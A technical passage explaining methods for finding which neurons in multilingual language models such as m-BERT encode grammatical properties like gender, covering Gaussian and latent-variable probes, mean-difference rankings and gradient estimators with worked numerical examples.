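When N is small, the formula makes the fitted variances much smaller than the sample variances. For d = 768 the denominator is N + 1,540, so the fitted variances are about 18 per cent of the sample variances for Irish feminine words, compared with 98 per cent for Czech feminine words, of which there are 88,003. Deleting rows and columns does not undo this shrinkage, so it also affects subsets of one or two neurons. Gaussians that are too narrow make the probe overconfident, which probably adds to the confident mistakes that lower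 its estimates of mutual information.

### Results for 36 languages

In their study of 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared m-BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word form a single vector regardless of context. They used log-likelihood to select 50 neurons for each property. They kept adding neurons even when the log-likelihood fell, because a neuron that leads to a few confident mistakes can still raise accuracy.

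| | m-BERT | fastText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons in the representation | 768 | 300 |
| Neurons needed for a typical property | about 35 | about 10 |
| As a share of the representation | 4.6% | 3.3% |

With two neurons, fastText had an average NMI of 0.306, about twice m-BERT's. With 50, it led by only 0.053. They concluded that fastText concentrates grammatical information more than m-BERT does. The difference is less striking when neurons are counted as a share of the representation, because m-BERT has more than twice as many to spread a property over. For the Indic languages, however, m-BERT was already ahead at two neurons.

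With 50 neurons, fastText had higher NMI than m-BERT for most properties, but m-BERT had higher NMI for gender, number and animacy. Context may explain part of this, since fastText uses the same vector for singular and plural "make".

The figure of 35 is roughly where the average curve flattens, not a formal cut-off. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also found that using the full vector instead of the best 50 neurons improved accuracy little or not at all. That supports the idea that a few neurons are enough, but a probe that models 768 coordinates poorly could also fail to improve even if the other 718 carried additional information.

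### Neurons that are not Gaussian

The probe underestimates the information in any neuron whose activations do not follow the Gaussian distribution it assumes. Suppose a neuron's value is within a few tenths of 1 for feminine words and of 0 for masculine words, except that 1 per cent of the words of each gender have the value 10. The neuron's value identifies the gender of 99 per cent of words, so it carries about 0.99 bits when the genders are equally common. But the rare large values inflate the fitted standard deviations from 0.1 to about 0.9 for feminine words and 1.0 for masculine words, so the two Gaussians overlap heavily. For a typical feminine word, the probe gives "feminine" a probability of only 0.62. It would estimate the neuron's information at about 0.35 bits and rank it below a neuron with Gaussian activations that carries half a bit.

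Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two coordinates in fastText that are informative about Portuguese number but clearly not jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian probe did not favour them, and the researchers found the pair only when they modelled the data with a mixture of a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution, which allows for extreme values. Antverg and Belinkov point out that choosing neurons by performance has this weakness in general, because an informative neuron stays out of the ranking if adding it does not improve the particular probe being used. For some properties, the Gaussian probe's accuracy fell below the majority baseline as neurons were added.

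### Differences between means

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a method that needs no probe at all, and called it Probeless. It computes the average representation q(v) of the words with each value and scores neuron j by how far apart these averages are:

score(j) = Σ |q(v)ⱼ − q(v′)ⱼ|, over all pairs of values v, v′

The method ranks neurons by their scores. For a property with two values, a neuron's score is the difference between two means. The method takes one pass over the data and has no settings to tune.

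With three values, such as the genders of Russian, the sum is always twice the distance between the highest and lowest mean. For given feminine and masculine means, a neuron therefore scores the same whether its neuter mean lies halfway between them or equals the masculine mean, even though its averages don't separate neuter from masculine in the second case. The score also doesn't depend on how common each value is.

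The next table shows the method applied to three invented neurons. Their activations are uncorrelated and Gaussian, with the same spread for both genders, and the two genders are equally common. The accuracy column gives the best possible accuracy from each neuron alone. The last column gives the neuron's weight from linear discriminant analysis, a classical way of fitting a linear classifier.

| | Feminine mean | Masculine mean | Probeless score | Standard deviation | Accuracy alone | Linear weight |
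| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 3 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 60% | 0.125 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 84% | 4 |
| Neuron 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0 |

Probeless ranks neuron 3 first, although neuron 4 is much better at predicting gender. Neuron 3's mean activations for the two genders are further apart, but its activations vary so much that those for the two genders overlap. Dividing each difference in means by the standard deviation would put neuron 4 first, with a score of 2.0 against 0.5 for neuron 3, but the published formula doesn't do this.

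The linear weights give the right order here, though they have the opposite bias. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the weights from discriminant analysis as

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two classes. The bracket is the mean difference, whose absolute values are the Probeless scores. For uncorrelated neurons, the formula divides each difference by the neuron's variance. Making a neuron's activations ten times larger thus multiplies its Probeless score by ten and divides its weight by ten, while its information stays the same. For correlated neurons, the inverse matrix also brings in suppressors. Multiplying the weights by Σ takes them out again and returns the mean difference, which in the six-row example is 2 for neuron 1 and 0 for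 neuron 2.

Probeless is therefore better suited to finding neurons that individually relate to gender than to building the most predictive set. It never picks a suppressor, it ranks two copies of a good neuron side by side even though the second adds nothing, and it misses neurons that are informative only in combination. However, Antverg and Belinkov found that in m-BERT its top neurons usually had more effect on the model's output than those from the other two methods.

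Mean differences are still used to study grammar in newer models. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) applied them to 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the average representation of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones, then classified new sentences by whether their representations pointed along the resulting direction or against it, a technique called mass-mean probing. They fitted the direction to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested it on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. They counted a dataset as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels and the difference was at least five points. The success rate ranged from 13.4 per cent of datasets for the smallest model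 to 94.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

Li and Kim chose the method because it is so simple that its success reflects the representations more than the probe. Their direction uses every coordinate of the final layer. They did not rank neurons, but sorting the direction's entries by absolute value would give exactly the Probeless ranking. Trained linear probes remain common, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* uses one with an L2 penalty.

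### Sparse probes and overlap scores

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) describes two further methods. Both look for neurons that respond to one value, such as "feminine", as opposed to everything else.

The first is a linear probe with only the L1 penalty. Most of its weights become zero, and sorting the remaining neurons by absolute weight gives the ranking. This works well if a few specialised neurons encode the value. If several correlated neurons share the information, the probe may keep one and discard the rest, and with a different sample of words it might keep a different one. The ranking also leaves out every neuron with zero weight, since the probe gives no way to order them.

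The second is intersection over union (IoU), which Mu and Andreas used to explain neurons in image classifiers. It treats a neuron as "on" for a word when its activation exceeds a threshold, and then computes

IoU = (words that are feminine and on) / (words that are feminine or on)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 words are feminine and a neuron's activation exceeds the threshold for 100 words, 80 of them feminine. Its intersection over union (IoU) is 80 / (400 + 100 − 80) = 0.19. If all 100 were feminine, it would still be only 0.25, so the score depends heavily on where the threshold lies. Fan and colleagues warn that ranking by IoU may select neurons that exceed the threshold whatever the word. With one threshold for all neurons, a neuron that exceeds it for all 1,000 words would have an IoU of 0.4 and rank above the one that responds mostly to feminine words. Ranking by IoU also misses neurons that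 signal a value by a strongly negative activation, which any linear probe could use.

### Assumptions and costs compared

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | Singly or jointly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear weights (elastic net) | A weighted sum of neurons predicts the property, and a large weight means an important neuron | One trained probe for each setting of the two penalties | Jointly, since all the weights depend on one another |
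| Gaussian probe | The representations for each value follow a Gaussian distribution, and greedy selection finds a good set | One mean and covariance matrix per value, then 37,175 subset scores to select 50 neurons | Jointly, with each neuron judged alongside those already chosen |
| Probeless | Important neurons have different averages for different values, and all neurons have comparable scales | One average per value and a sort | Singly |
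| L1 probe | A few specialised neurons encode the value | One trained probe per value for each setting of the penalty | Jointly, though it may keep only one of several correlated neurons |
| IoU | A neuron signals a value by a high activation, and the threshold is well chosen | One count per neuron and value | Singly |

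## Training one probe for every subset of neurons

The Gaussian probe can score any subset of neurons without retraining, but it has to assume that the representations follow a Gaussian distribution. Stańczak and colleagues dropped that assumption. They trained an ordinary classifier on randomly drawn subsets to predict the property from whichever neurons it receives. The subset is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in a probabilistic model, and training fits a distribution over subsets along with the classifier's weights. This single probe replaces the 37,175 that greedy selection of 50 neurons would otherwise need.

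### A probe that reads a random subset

From here on, p stands for the probe's probabilities and q for a distribution over subsets. Let r be a word's representation, with d neurons, and let r_C be the same vector with zeros in place of every neuron outside the subset C. The probe is linear, and a function called a softmax turns its scores into probabilities:

p(v | r, C) = softmax(W r_C)

W holds the probe's weights. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues used a linear probe of this kind to study 43 languages. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) applied it to BLOOM, a multilingual model with between 1,024 and 2,048 neurons per layer in the sizes they studied.

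Replacing a neuron's value with zero treats the value as known to be zero, rather than as unknown. If a neuron averages 5 over all words and has a weight of 0.4 for "feminine", zeroing it lowers the feminine score by 2 on average, whatever the word's gender. The Gaussian probe instead averages over the possible values of the missing neurons. The latent-variable probe cannot do that, but it is trained with some neurons set to zero, and weights that cause large shifts of this kind give poor predictions during training.

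The model also needs a prior, the probability of each subset before seeing any labels. Stańczak and colleagues used a uniform prior, which gives each of the 2^d subsets the same probability, p(C) = 1/2^d. The probability of a value is then the average of the probe's predictions over all subsets:

p(v | r) = Σ p(v | r, C) p(C), over all subsets C

Ideally, training would maximise the logarithm of this probability, summed over the training words. But for m-BERT, computing the probability for each word requires a separate sum over about 10^231 subsets of neurons.

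### Deriving the lower bound

Variational inference replaces the logarithm of the sum with something that random sampling can estimate. Take any distribution q(C) that gives every subset a positive probability, and multiply and divide each term by it:

log p(v | r) = log Σ q(C) × [ p(v | r, C) p(C) / q(C) ]

The right side is now the logarithm of an average under q. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm curves downwards. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound:

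log p(v | r) ≥ Σ q(C) log [ p(v | r, C) p(C) / q(C) ]

Splitting the logarithm into its parts gives

log p(v | r) ≥ E_q[log p(v | r, C)] + E_q[log p(C)] + H(q)

E_q is the average over subsets drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q. The first term is larger when q favours subsets that predict the label well. With a uniform prior, the middle term is the constant −d log 2. The entropy term is larger when q spreads its probability over many subsets.

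The difference between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior p(C | v, r), the probability of each subset once the label is known. Raising the bound by changing q therefore brings q closer to the posterior, and the two sides are equal if q matches it. q is called the variational distribution because it is a manageable approximation to a posterior that cannot be computed in practice.

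The variational bound is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the probabilistic model that averages over subsets, and it is used only to train the probe. It differs from the bound in the first section, where the probe's log-likelihood gives a lower bound on mutual information.

### A case with three neurons

This example uses invented numbers and three neurons, which have only eight subsets, so everything can be worked out exactly. A word has the representation r = (2, 1, −1). The property has two values, positive and negative, and the correct value for this word is positive. The probe has weights (1, 0.5, 0) and gives "positive" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum of weight times activation over the neurons in the subset. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

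Neuron 3 has zero weight, so including it changes nothing, and the eight subsets give only four different predictions.

| Neurons in the subset, ignoring neuron 3 | Score s | Probability of "positive" | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither 1 nor 2 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 2 only | 0.5 | 0.622 | −0.474 |
| 1 only | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 0.924 | −0.079 |

The average probability is 0.732, so the exact log-likelihood is log 0.732 = −0.312. If q is uniform, the entropy and the prior cancel, so the bound is the average of the last column, −0.343.

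Neuron 1 helps more than the others, so q should include it more often. If its inclusion probability rises from 0.5 to 0.62, with neurons 2 and 3 left at 0.5, the average log-probability rises to −0.286. The entropy falls by 0.029, so the bound is −0.315. At 0.8, the average log-probability rises further to −0.199, but the entropy is 0.193 lower than at 0.5, and the bound drops to −0.392.

The best value for neuron 1 is close to its posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, subsets that contain neuron 1 hold (0.881 + 0.924) / (0.500 + 0.622 + 0.881 + 0.924) = 0.617 of the posterior probability. The same calculation gives 0.528 for neuron 2 and exactly 0.5 for neuron 3. Adjusting the value for neuron 2 as well raises the bound to −0.313. A gap of about 0.001 remains because q includes each neuron independently, while neurons 1 and 2 are slightly dependent in the posterior.

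Neuron 1 is by far the most useful, but its posterior probability is only 0.62 because a single word is weak evidence about which neurons matter.

### One distribution for all the words

The model draws a new subset for every word. The full objective sums the bound over the N training words. Each word has its own sum over subsets, posterior and entropy term, but all words share a single q.

Suppose a second word has the representation (−2, 1, −1) and is also positive. Neuron 1's value favors the wrong label for this word, and its posterior probability is 0.21. With neurons 2 and 3 at 0.5, the best shared probability for neuron 1 is 0.40, which differs from its posterior for either word. No shared q can match both posteriors, so some of the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood remains however flexible q is.

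Drawing a subset per word also fits awkwardly with the purpose of the method, which is to find one set of neurons for the whole language. A model closer to that purpose would draw one subset and use it for every word. Its lower bound would be

Σ E_q[log p(vₙ | rₙ, C)] − d log 2 + H(q)

where the sum runs over the words and the entropy appears once, instead of N times. Dividing by N shows the difference: the average word has an entropy term with weight 1/N instead of 1. With many words, the posterior over a shared subset would concentrate on a few subsets, because each word adds evidence about the same choice.

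### Scaling down the entropy

Stańczak and colleagues multiplied the entropy term by 0.01 and report that this slightly improved performance. The next table shows the effect in the three-neuron case, with neurons 2 and 3 still at 0.5.

| Probability of including neuron 1 | Average log-probability | Bound | Bound with entropy × 0.01 | The same without the constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
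| 0.5 | −0.343 | −0.343 | −2.402 | −0.322 |
| 0.62 | −0.286 | −0.315 | −2.345 | −0.265 |
| 0.8 | −0.199 | −0.392 | −2.260 | −0.180 |
| 1 | −0.103 | −0.796 | −2.168 | −0.089 |

The scaled objective is still a lower bound, since the entropy of a distribution over subsets is never negative and shrinking it can only reduce the total. The bound is very loose, however, and it holds only with the constant from the prior, which is −log 8 = −2.079 here. Leaving the constant out doesn't affect training, because it doesn't depend on any parameter, but the numbers in the last column are then no longer a bound, because three of the four are above the true log-likelihood of −0.312.

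The best q also changes. When q includes neurons independently, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a simple rule for each neuron:

log [ qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ) ] = (average gain from including neuron i) / (weight of the entropy term)

Here qᵢ is the probability of including neuron i, and the gain is the increase in the log-probability of the correct value, averaged over words and over the other neurons in the subset. Neuron 1's gain is 0.481, which gives a probability of 0.618 with the full entropy term. With an entropy weight of 0.01, the log-odds are 48 and the probability is almost exactly 1. Neuron 2 then has a gain of 0.048 and a probability of 0.992, although its posterior probability is 0.528. With this weight, q approximates the posterior that would result if every word counted 100 times, rather than the model's actual posterior.

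The shared-subset model would have a weight of 0.01 with 100 training words, so the scaling moves the objective towards finding a single subset that works for many words at once. Stańczak and colleagues do not give this as their reason for the scaling.

The three-neuron case also exaggerates the effect. In m-BERT, 768 neurons contribute to a good prediction. For two equally common genders, a probe can gain at most 0.69 nats per word on average over guessing. If all the neurons contributed equally, each would gain about 0.0009 nats. The full entropy term would then hold every probability at 0.5002, so q would barely differ from the prior. With the scaled term, the probabilities would be 0.52. A stronger neuron with a gain of 0.05 nats would have a probability of 0.51 with the full term and 0.993 with the scaled one. Scaling therefore lets q give the strongest neurons high probabilities while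 most of the others stay close to 0.5, which probably explains why it helped.

### Poisson sampling

Training requires a q that is easy to sample from and whose entropy is easy to compute. Stańczak and colleagues compared two forms for q, both from survey sampling. Each has one parameter φᵢ per neuron, which gives the neuron a positive weight wᵢ = exp(φᵢ).

In Poisson sampling, every neuron has its own biased coin, and the subset consists of the neurons whose coins land heads. The probability of heads is qᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + wᵢ), so φᵢ is the log-odds of including the neuron. The probability of a whole subset is a product:

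q(C) = Π qᵢ (for i in C) × Π (1 − qᵢ) (for i not in C)

Because the flips are independent, the entropy is the sum of the entropies of the coins:

H(q) = −Σ [ qᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − qᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ) ]

Drawing a subset and computing the entropy both take a number of steps proportional to d, so 768 for m-BERT.

The size of the subset is random, with mean Σ qᵢ and variance Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). If every probability is 0.5, a subset of m-BERT's 768 neurons contains 384 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A subset of 50 neurons would be 24 standard deviations below the mean, so in practice it would never be sampled. The probe would train almost entirely on sets of 340 to 430 neurons, but greedy selection uses it to score sets of 1 to 50. Learning changes the probabilities, but the average subset size falls to 50 only if most neurons have a probability close to zero.

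### Conditional Poisson sampling

The alternative first draws a size k and then draws a subset of exactly that size. Stańczak and colleagues made all sizes from 1 to d equally likely. Given the size, the probability of a subset is proportional to the product of its neurons' weights:

q(C | k) = Π wᵢ (for i in C) / Z_k

Z_k is the sum of these products over all subsets of size k. Poisson sampling would give the same distribution if one discarded every draw whose size is not k, which is where the name comes from.

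Z_k has as many terms as there are subsets of size k, but a short calculation gives it exactly. Meister, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search*, describe it as a weighted version of Pascal's triangle. Let Z(n, k) be the sum for subsets of size k that use only the first n neurons. Every such subset either leaves out neuron n or includes it, so

Z(n, k) = Z(n−1, k) + wₙ Z(n−1, k−1)

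with Z(n, 0) = 1, and Z(n, k) = 0 when k is larger than n. Take three neurons with weights 3, 1 and 1:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first neuron only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| first two neurons | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| all three neurons | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Adding the products for the subsets of size 2 confirms the last row: 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 7.

The same table makes it possible to draw a subset. Go through the neurons from last to first, keeping count of how many places k are still open, and include neuron n with probability

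wₙ Z(n−1, k−1) / Z(n, k)

To draw two of the three neurons, the sampler first includes neuron 3 with probability 1 × 4 / 7. If neuron 3 is included, the sampler includes neuron 2 with probability 1 × 1 / 4. If neuron 2 is then left out, the sampler includes neuron 1 with probability 1. The subset {1, 3} is therefore drawn with the correct probability, 4/7 × 3/4 = 3/7, and the procedure always selects exactly two neurons.

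Computing the entropy also requires πᵢ(k), the probability that a subset of size k contains neuron i. Meister and colleagues give it as (wᵢ / Z_k) × ∂Z_k/∂wᵢ, which standard software computes by automatic differentiation. For neuron 1 and k = 2, it is 3/7 × 2 = 6/7. The entropy for a fixed size is log Z_k − Σ πᵢ(k) log wᵢ, and the entropy of the whole distribution is log d plus the average of these entropies over all sizes.

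With sizes up to 768, the table has about 295,000 entries, and the program must recompute it after every update of the weights. Some entries are also far too large for ordinary single-precision arithmetic to store (Z_384 is about 10^229 if all the weights are 1), so the program has to work with logarithms. *SIMPLE* (Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) reorganises the calculation for parallel hardware, so that the number of successive steps grows only with log k × log d. In later studies, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues chose Poisson sampling, as did Wang and colleagues, on the grounds that it takes less computation and performs about as well.

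### Why the size of the training subsets may matter

Under conditional Poisson sampling with uniform sizes, 6.5 per cent of the subsets have 50 neurons or fewer. Five draws have a 29 per cent chance of including at least one such subset, so training regularly includes subsets of the sizes that greedy selection uses.

A linear probe has a single weight per neuron, which it uses for subsets of every size. Suppose each neuron adds 0.01 to the score for the correct gender. With 384 neurons, the score is 3.84 and the probability is 0.98. With 50 neurons, the score is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62, even if those neurons would justify a more confident answer. Training on small sets as well as large ones pushes the weights toward a compromise between sizes, which training only on large sets does not do.

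How often each subset size occurs suggests that conditional Poisson sampling should give better results on small subsets and perhaps worse ones on large subsets. This is an inference, not an experimental finding. Training the same sampler with different size distributions, for example with sizes from 1 to 100 only, would test it directly.

### Gradients for the probe and for the sampler

Training uses gradient ascent to adjust the probe's weights W and the sampler's parameters φ. The bound still averages over 2^d subsets, so both gradients have to be estimated from randomly drawn subsets.

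The distribution q doesn't depend on the probe's parameters W, so the probe's gradient is the average of the gradients for individual subsets. To estimate it, the researcher draws M subsets from q, computes the gradient of log p(v | r, C) with respect to W for each, and takes the mean. Stańczak and colleagues used M = 5.

The sampler's gradient is harder because φ determines which subsets come up. A draw either contains a neuron or doesn't, so there is no smooth path from a small change in φ to a change in the prediction. REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning also known as the score function estimator, gets round this with the identity ∇q = q ∇log q. Writing f(C) for log p(v | r, C), it gives

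∇ E_q[f(C)] = Σ f(C) ∇q(C) = E_q[ f(C) ∇log q(C) ]

This is an average under q again, so five draws can estimate it. For Poisson sampling, the derivative of log q(C) with respect to φᵢ is 1 − qᵢ if the subset contains neuron i and −qᵢ if it doesn't. The gradient of the entropy term comes from the exact formula, without sampling.

REINFORCE is unbiased, so its estimates average to the true gradient over many draws, but a single draw can be far off. In the three-neuron case with all probabilities at 0.5, the true gradient for neuron 1 is 0.120, which correctly pushes its probability up. A draw of neuron 1 alone gives −0.127 × 0.5 = −0.063, which pushes it down. Every draw that contains neuron 1 pushes the wrong way because log-probabilities are negative. The average is still correct because the draws without neuron 1 push its probability up more strongly. Neuron 3 has a true gradient of zero,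 but its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.213, which comes entirely from the other neurons' effect on the prediction.

Subtracting a baseline from f(C), such as its average over subsets, removes much of this noise without changing the expected gradient. With the exact average of −0.343 as the baseline, every draw pushes neuron 1 in the right direction, and the standard deviation falls from 0.176 to 0.040. In practice, the baseline for each draw can be the mean of f(C) over the other four draws. The REINFORCE formula of Stańczak and colleagues doesn't include a baseline.

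The bound contains log p(C), which is −532 for 768 neurons. Its expected contribution to the REINFORCE gradient is zero, but if a reimplementation of the probe leaves it inside f(C), the noise from five draws will outweigh everything else in the gradient. The published gradient formulas also sum the five draws without dividing by five, which is probably a mistake. Following them literally would make the data term five times as large and reduce the effective weight of the entropy from 0.01 to 0.002.

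### Later gradient estimators

Learning which k inputs to use is a common problem in machine learning, and researchers have since developed better estimators for it. SIMPLE, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, applies to conditional Poisson sampling with a fixed size. It samples subsets exactly to compute predictions, but computes the gradient as if the prediction depended smoothly on each neuron's inclusion probability πᵢ(k), which it calculates exactly with the recurrence above. Treating a discrete choice as smooth in this way is called straight-through estimation. It introduces some bias, but unlike REINFORCE, it uses information about how the prediction would change with a little more or less of each neuron.

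Ahmed and colleagues tested this on subsets of 5 out of 10 variables. There are only 252 such subsets, so the true gradient can be computed. REINFORCE had no bias but high variance. SIMPLE had lower variance than REINFORCE and less bias than the other approximate methods tested.

The same idea works for independent coin flips, where neuron i is included with probability qᵢ. The table compares single-draw estimates in the three-neuron case, with all probabilities set to 0.5.

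| Estimator | Neuron 1: average | Neuron 1: standard deviation | Neuron 3: average | Neuron 3: standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0 | 0.213 |
| REINFORCE with the exact average as baseline | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.127 |
| Straight-through | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0 | 0 |

The straight-through estimate for neuron 1 is about 12 per cent too large. For neuron 3 it is exactly zero on every draw, because the probe gives that neuron no weight. This is a considerable advantage with 768 neurons, most of which are nearly irrelevant to any one property.

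Score function estimators work better than their reputation suggests when they use a baseline. Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2024), in *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling*, trained classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from 30 of an image's 784 pixels, learning which pixels to use. With five draws per step, as in the latent-variable probe, plain REINFORCE gave 62.7 per cent accuracy. Using the mean of the other draws as a baseline raised accuracy to 92.1 per cent and increased total running time only from 17.0 to 17.4 minutes.

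The follow-up, *SFESS* (Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour, 2025), included reconstructing an image from 50 of its 784 pixels, a task almost the same size as choosing 50 of m-BERT's neurons. The reconstruction error was 0.189 with plain REINFORCE, 0.132 with a baseline from 32 draws, and 0.133 with SIMPLE. On another task, training an autoencoder whose hidden code consists of small subsets, SIMPLE did better in most settings. The baseline's main drawback is that it requires several predictions per step, which can take a lot of computation for a large network but takes little for a linear probe.

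Plain REINFORCE probably harms the latent-variable probe less than it harmed these classifiers. In the pixel experiments, the learned distribution determines which inputs the final classifier uses, whereas in the probe, q only supplies training subsets. Greedy selection later chooses the neurons using the trained weights W. If q is badly fitted, the probe trains on less useful subsets, but it still learns to predict from subsets.

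Researchers are still working on the trade-off between bias and variance. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) also maximises a lower bound with binary latent variables, and reduces variance with an unbiased estimator that compares pairs of correlated draws. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) adds two standard variance-reduction techniques to a straight-through method that has little bias but high variance. *GradInf* (2026) reinterprets many existing estimators within one framework and notes that none works well in all settings. For this probe, the baseline is the easiest improvement because the probe already takes the five draws it needs.

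### The training recipe

Stańczak and colleagues trained with Adam, a standard gradient method, and used the same elastic net penalties on W as the linear-weight method, with both λ₁ and λ₂ at 0.00001. With Poisson sampling, the procedure is:

```
set aside 10% of the training words for early stopping
initialise the probe weights W and the sampler parameters φ

for up to 2,000 epochs:
    for each batch of words:
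        for each word (v, r) in the batch:
            draw subsets C1, ..., C5 from q
            for each m, compute f_m = log p(v | r, C_m)

        gradient for W: average of ∇ f_m, minus the gradient
                        of the elastic net penalty
        gradient for φ: average of f_m × ∇ log q(C_m),
                        plus 0.01 × ∇ H(q)
        update W and φ with Adam

    stop if the score on the set-aside words has not
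    improved for 50 epochs

keep W for greedy selection
```

The paper gives no learning rate or batch size, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose them. Because all words share q, a program could use the same five subsets for a whole batch. This saves time and leaves the gradients correct on average, but it makes them noisier because the draws are no longer independent across words.

### The linear probe and dropout as special cases

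Suppose that q always draws the full set of neurons. The average over subsets then reduces to a single prediction from the whole representation, the entropy is zero, and the objective becomes

log p(v | r) − d log 2

where p(v | r) is now the prediction from all the neurons. The constant doesn't affect training, so this is an ordinary linear probe. With the same elastic net penalties, it is the probe of Dalvi and colleagues, which Stańczak and colleagues used as a baseline. In their framework, that probe is a latent-variable model with an extremely rigid q. As a bound it is poor: in the three-neuron case it gives −0.079 − 2.079 = −2.158, against a true log-likelihood of −0.312. It also gives the probe no practice at predicting from anything less than the full set.

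At the other extreme, q stays at the prior and every neuron has a fixed probability of 0.5. The entropy and prior terms then cancel, so the objective is the average log-probability under random masks. This is almost the same as dropout, which sets random inputs or units to zero during training. Dropout usually also scales up the remaining values to compensate for the missing ones, but the latent-variable probe does not. A network trained with dropout normally receives all its inputs when it is in use, and dropout is supposed to make that full network more reliable. The latent-variable probe needs to work on the small subsets themselves.

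If all the weights are equal and all subset sizes are equally likely, conditional Poisson sampling is practically the same as picking a dropout rate at random between 0 and 1 for each draw, then dropping each neuron independently with that probability.

Comparing these two cases would show how much the learned q contributes. A probe trained with random masks would have no sampler to fit, no REINFORCE noise and no entropy weight to choose. If it scored subsets just as well, most of the benefit would come from masking rather than variational inference. This is plausible given the earlier estimate that the full entropy term would keep m-BERT's probabilities close to 0.5. A comparison with the linear baseline can't separate the two effects, because that baseline lacks both the masks and the learned q.

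### What one set of weights costs

Training on random subsets makes a probe usable on every subset, but not optimal on any of them. The suppressor example from the previous section shows how far from optimal it can be. To cancel the noise in neuron 1 by subtracting neuron 2, a probe needs large weights of equal size and opposite sign. If only neuron 1 is available, large weights turn the noise into confident mistakes.

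A linear probe trained without penalties, and with each neuron present half the time, has weights of about 0.87 for neuron 1 and −0.40 for neuron 2. With both neurons, it extracts 0.41 bits of the available 1. With neuron 1 alone, it extracts 0.21 bits, slightly less than the 0.22 that a linear probe trained on that neuron alone would extract. Greedy selection would still correctly add neuron 2, because the probe extracts more from the pair than from neuron 1, but the probe underestimates what the two neurons encode together by more than half.

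If q learned to include both neurons almost every time, the weights would move towards the subtraction and the estimate for the pair would approach 1 bit. The estimate for neuron 1 alone would get worse and could fall below zero. Greedy selection starts by scoring single neurons, so a q that concentrates on the best large subsets can make its first choices less reliable.

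## Selecting neurons and judging the selection

With a trained latent-variable probe, greedy selection takes little compute. At each step, the procedure adds the neuron that yields the highest total log-probability for the correct values in the validation set.

```
chosen = empty list
scores[n, v] = 0 for every validation word n and value v

repeat k times:
    for each neuron i not in chosen:
        trial[n, v] = scores[n, v] + W[v, i] × r[n, i]
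        total[i] = sum over n of log p(correct value of n),
                   from a softmax of trial[n, ·]
    add the neuron with the highest total to chosen
    add its contribution W[v, i] × r[n, i] to scores
```

A linear probe's score for each value is a sum over neurons, so trying one more neuron adds only one term per word and value. With 10,000 validation words and three genders, selecting 50 neurons takes about 1.1 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. Stańczak and colleagues report that their experiments on English number took a few minutes or less with a single trained probe, and several hours when they retrained the probe for every candidate set.

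Sorting the neurons by the learned parameters φ of the probe's sampler would take even less computation, but the published studies use greedy selection. One argument for greedy selection is that it measures how much a neuron adds to the few already chosen. φ reflects how much the neuron helps on average when it joins a random subset, which under Poisson sampling typically contains hundreds of others.

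The probe's published formula, softmax(W r_C), has no intercept, which can put a useless neuron on the list. With an empty subset, the probe gives every value the same probability. For the Bulgarian gender frequencies in the first section, this is 0.07 bits worse than predicting the frequencies themselves. A neuron with the same non-zero activation for every word carries no information about gender, but it could recover those 0.07 bits by acting as an intercept. Adding an intercept to the probe removes the problem.

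### Redundant neurons and neurons that only work together

The next example uses invented neurons and their true mutual information with gender, so any error must come from the search. Neurons 1 and 2 are the pair from the suppressor example. Neuron 1 is signal plus noise and neuron 2 is the same noise, so subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives the gender. Neuron 3 is +1 or −1 and matches the gender of 90 per cent of words, regardless of the noise. Neuron 4 is an exact copy of neuron 3. The table shows how many bits of information the list would have after adding each neuron.

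| Step | Add neuron 1 | Add neuron 2 | Add neuron 3 | Add neuron 4 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | neuron 3 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.53 | – | 0.53 | neuron 1 |
| 3 | – | 1.00 | – | 0.69 | neuron 2 |

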